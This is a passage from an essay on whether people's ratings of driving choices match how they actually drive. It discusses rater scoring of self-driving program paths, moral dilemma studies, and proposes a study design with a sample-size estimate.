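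Every path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. In the van example, waiting would probably score 9 because it is inefficient. Crossing the line would score 8 because it is illegal, as would squeezing past if the rater considered it unsafe. Raters who would cross the line themselves might therefore still give waiting the highest score. Raters can deduct extra points when a path has several faults, but the scores partly reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the instructions. Raters also have hindsight, because they can play the clip forward to see how each path would have worked out.

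Xu and colleagues use the ratings to evaluate driving programs. A program scores high if its planned path is close to one that raters liked. They also measure the average distance between each program's path and the one the car took. Across 19 submissions, programs that stayed closer to the recorded path tended to get higher rater scores, but the relationship was mild. WayNet had one of the lowest average distances, 2.8 units (presumably meters), but a much lower rater score than most. HMVLM was further from the recordings than many programs but had one of the highest rater scores.

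If raters always preferred what the car did, we might expect a stronger relationship. The weak one may reflect a gap between how people drive and how they judge driving, but differences in speed could also produce it. Suppose a program follows the recorded car's path at 11 meters per second instead of 12. After five seconds it is 5 meters behind, and its average distance from the recorded car is about 2.5 meters, nearly as large as WayNet's. Yet if raters gave the recorded path 10 points, the program would also get 10, because the scoring allows a difference of 7.2 meters along the road at five seconds. It also allows 1.8 meters sideways, so the score may not show whether a car crossed a line.

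The comparison is also between programs rather than drivers, since the rated paths came from a model. The published scores don't show what raters thought of the recorded path. Some of the recorded driving was automated, so even a clear gap between the ratings and the recorded driving would not necessarily mean that people's judgments differ from how people drive.

Xu and colleagues could measure the gap more directly by adding the recorded path to each set without telling the raters which one it was. Evidence from other projects suggests that raters would often approve of it. In Song and colleagues' study, a researcher usually preferred the human's path, and DriveJudge's annotators accepted most of the human driving that had scored badly under fixed rules. However, neither project asked the drivers for their own judgments.

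### Who is right when they differ

A mismatch between judgments and driving could mean that drivers fall short of their own standards. Six of Pradhan and colleagues' 16 participants wished they had responded differently, and most of those six wished they had driven more slowly or paid more attention. Their regrets are evidence of a lapse, but not of wrong priorities. If people drove more in line with their judgments when they had more time, the judgments would probably be the better guide to their priorities.

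Raters may also miss something the driver knew. A driver who waits behind the van may have a passenger who gets carsick, or know that cars often come fast around the next corner. Researchers could show drivers their own clips and ask for their reasons. A reason the researchers can check, such as the carsick passenger, would support the driver's choice. Other reasons might be excuses the driver thought of afterwards.

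People may also want a machine to follow different priorities from their own. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, even when they imagined being in the car with their own child. But *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* reports that people preferred to buy cars that would protect the occupants.

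This is a conflict between what people want from cars in general and what they want from their own car. It doesn't show that they hold machines and human drivers to different standards. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies suggesting that people want both to make similar choices in road-accident dilemmas. Someone could want every driver, human or machine, to wait behind the van and still be annoyed when their own taxi waits.

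Sometimes a machine shouldn't copy people even when their judgments and driving agree. Sütfeld and colleagues' participants strongly favored children in both text and virtual reality, but a German government ethics commission ruled out choosing between potential victims by age or gender. No such ruling exists for most conflicts between traffic rules, so someone has to choose whether the machine should follow what people do, what they approve of, or what they would buy.

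### The same people and the same conflicts

A proper test would ask people about a set of conflicts and then have the same people drive through them. The set should include the van on a clear road and in steady oncoming traffic, with working brakes and enough time to wait. For each conflict, participants should say what they would do, what a driver should do and what a self-driving car should do. Without separate answers, a person who gives in to impatience could look the same as one who has different standards for machines.

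Half of the participants should drive first and half should answer the questions first, preferably with several weeks between the two sessions. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a study of 40 people in which those who started with written dilemmas were more likely to choose differently in virtual reality, while those who started in virtual reality answered more consistently. If all participants followed the same order, researchers could mistake a wish to be consistent for a real match between judgments and driving.

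Researchers should include some drives without a conflict, such as passing a van with plenty of room, to show how often people fail to steer as they intend. They should also use a mirror image of any conflict where drivers might swerve, to separate drivers' priorities from a habit of swerving right.

Each driver should also meet some conflicts twice, to show how consistent their choices are. Suppose drivers have fixed preferences but make occasional random slips, so they repeat their choice 80 percent of the time. Even if we knew every driver's preference, we would predict only about 89 percent of their choices. Answers that matched 85 percent would then be nearly as good as possible, but would fall further short if drivers were perfectly consistent.

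If the true match rate is near 80 percent, about 250 drivers would be enough to measure it to within 5 percentage points for one conflict. That is about 15 times as many drivers as Pradhan and colleagues tested, but only moderately more than Faulhaber and colleagues tested.

Driving in the simulator would still carry no real danger, so some participants should also have cameras in their own cars. If 100 of them each met a suitable van once a week, ten weeks would produce about 1,000 real choices to compare with their written answers and simulated driving. Researchers can't collect real choices between leaving the road and hitting a car, because hardly anyone would face one. But if simulated driving predicted real choices much better than written answers did across several common conflicts, it would probably predict choices in the rare ones better too.
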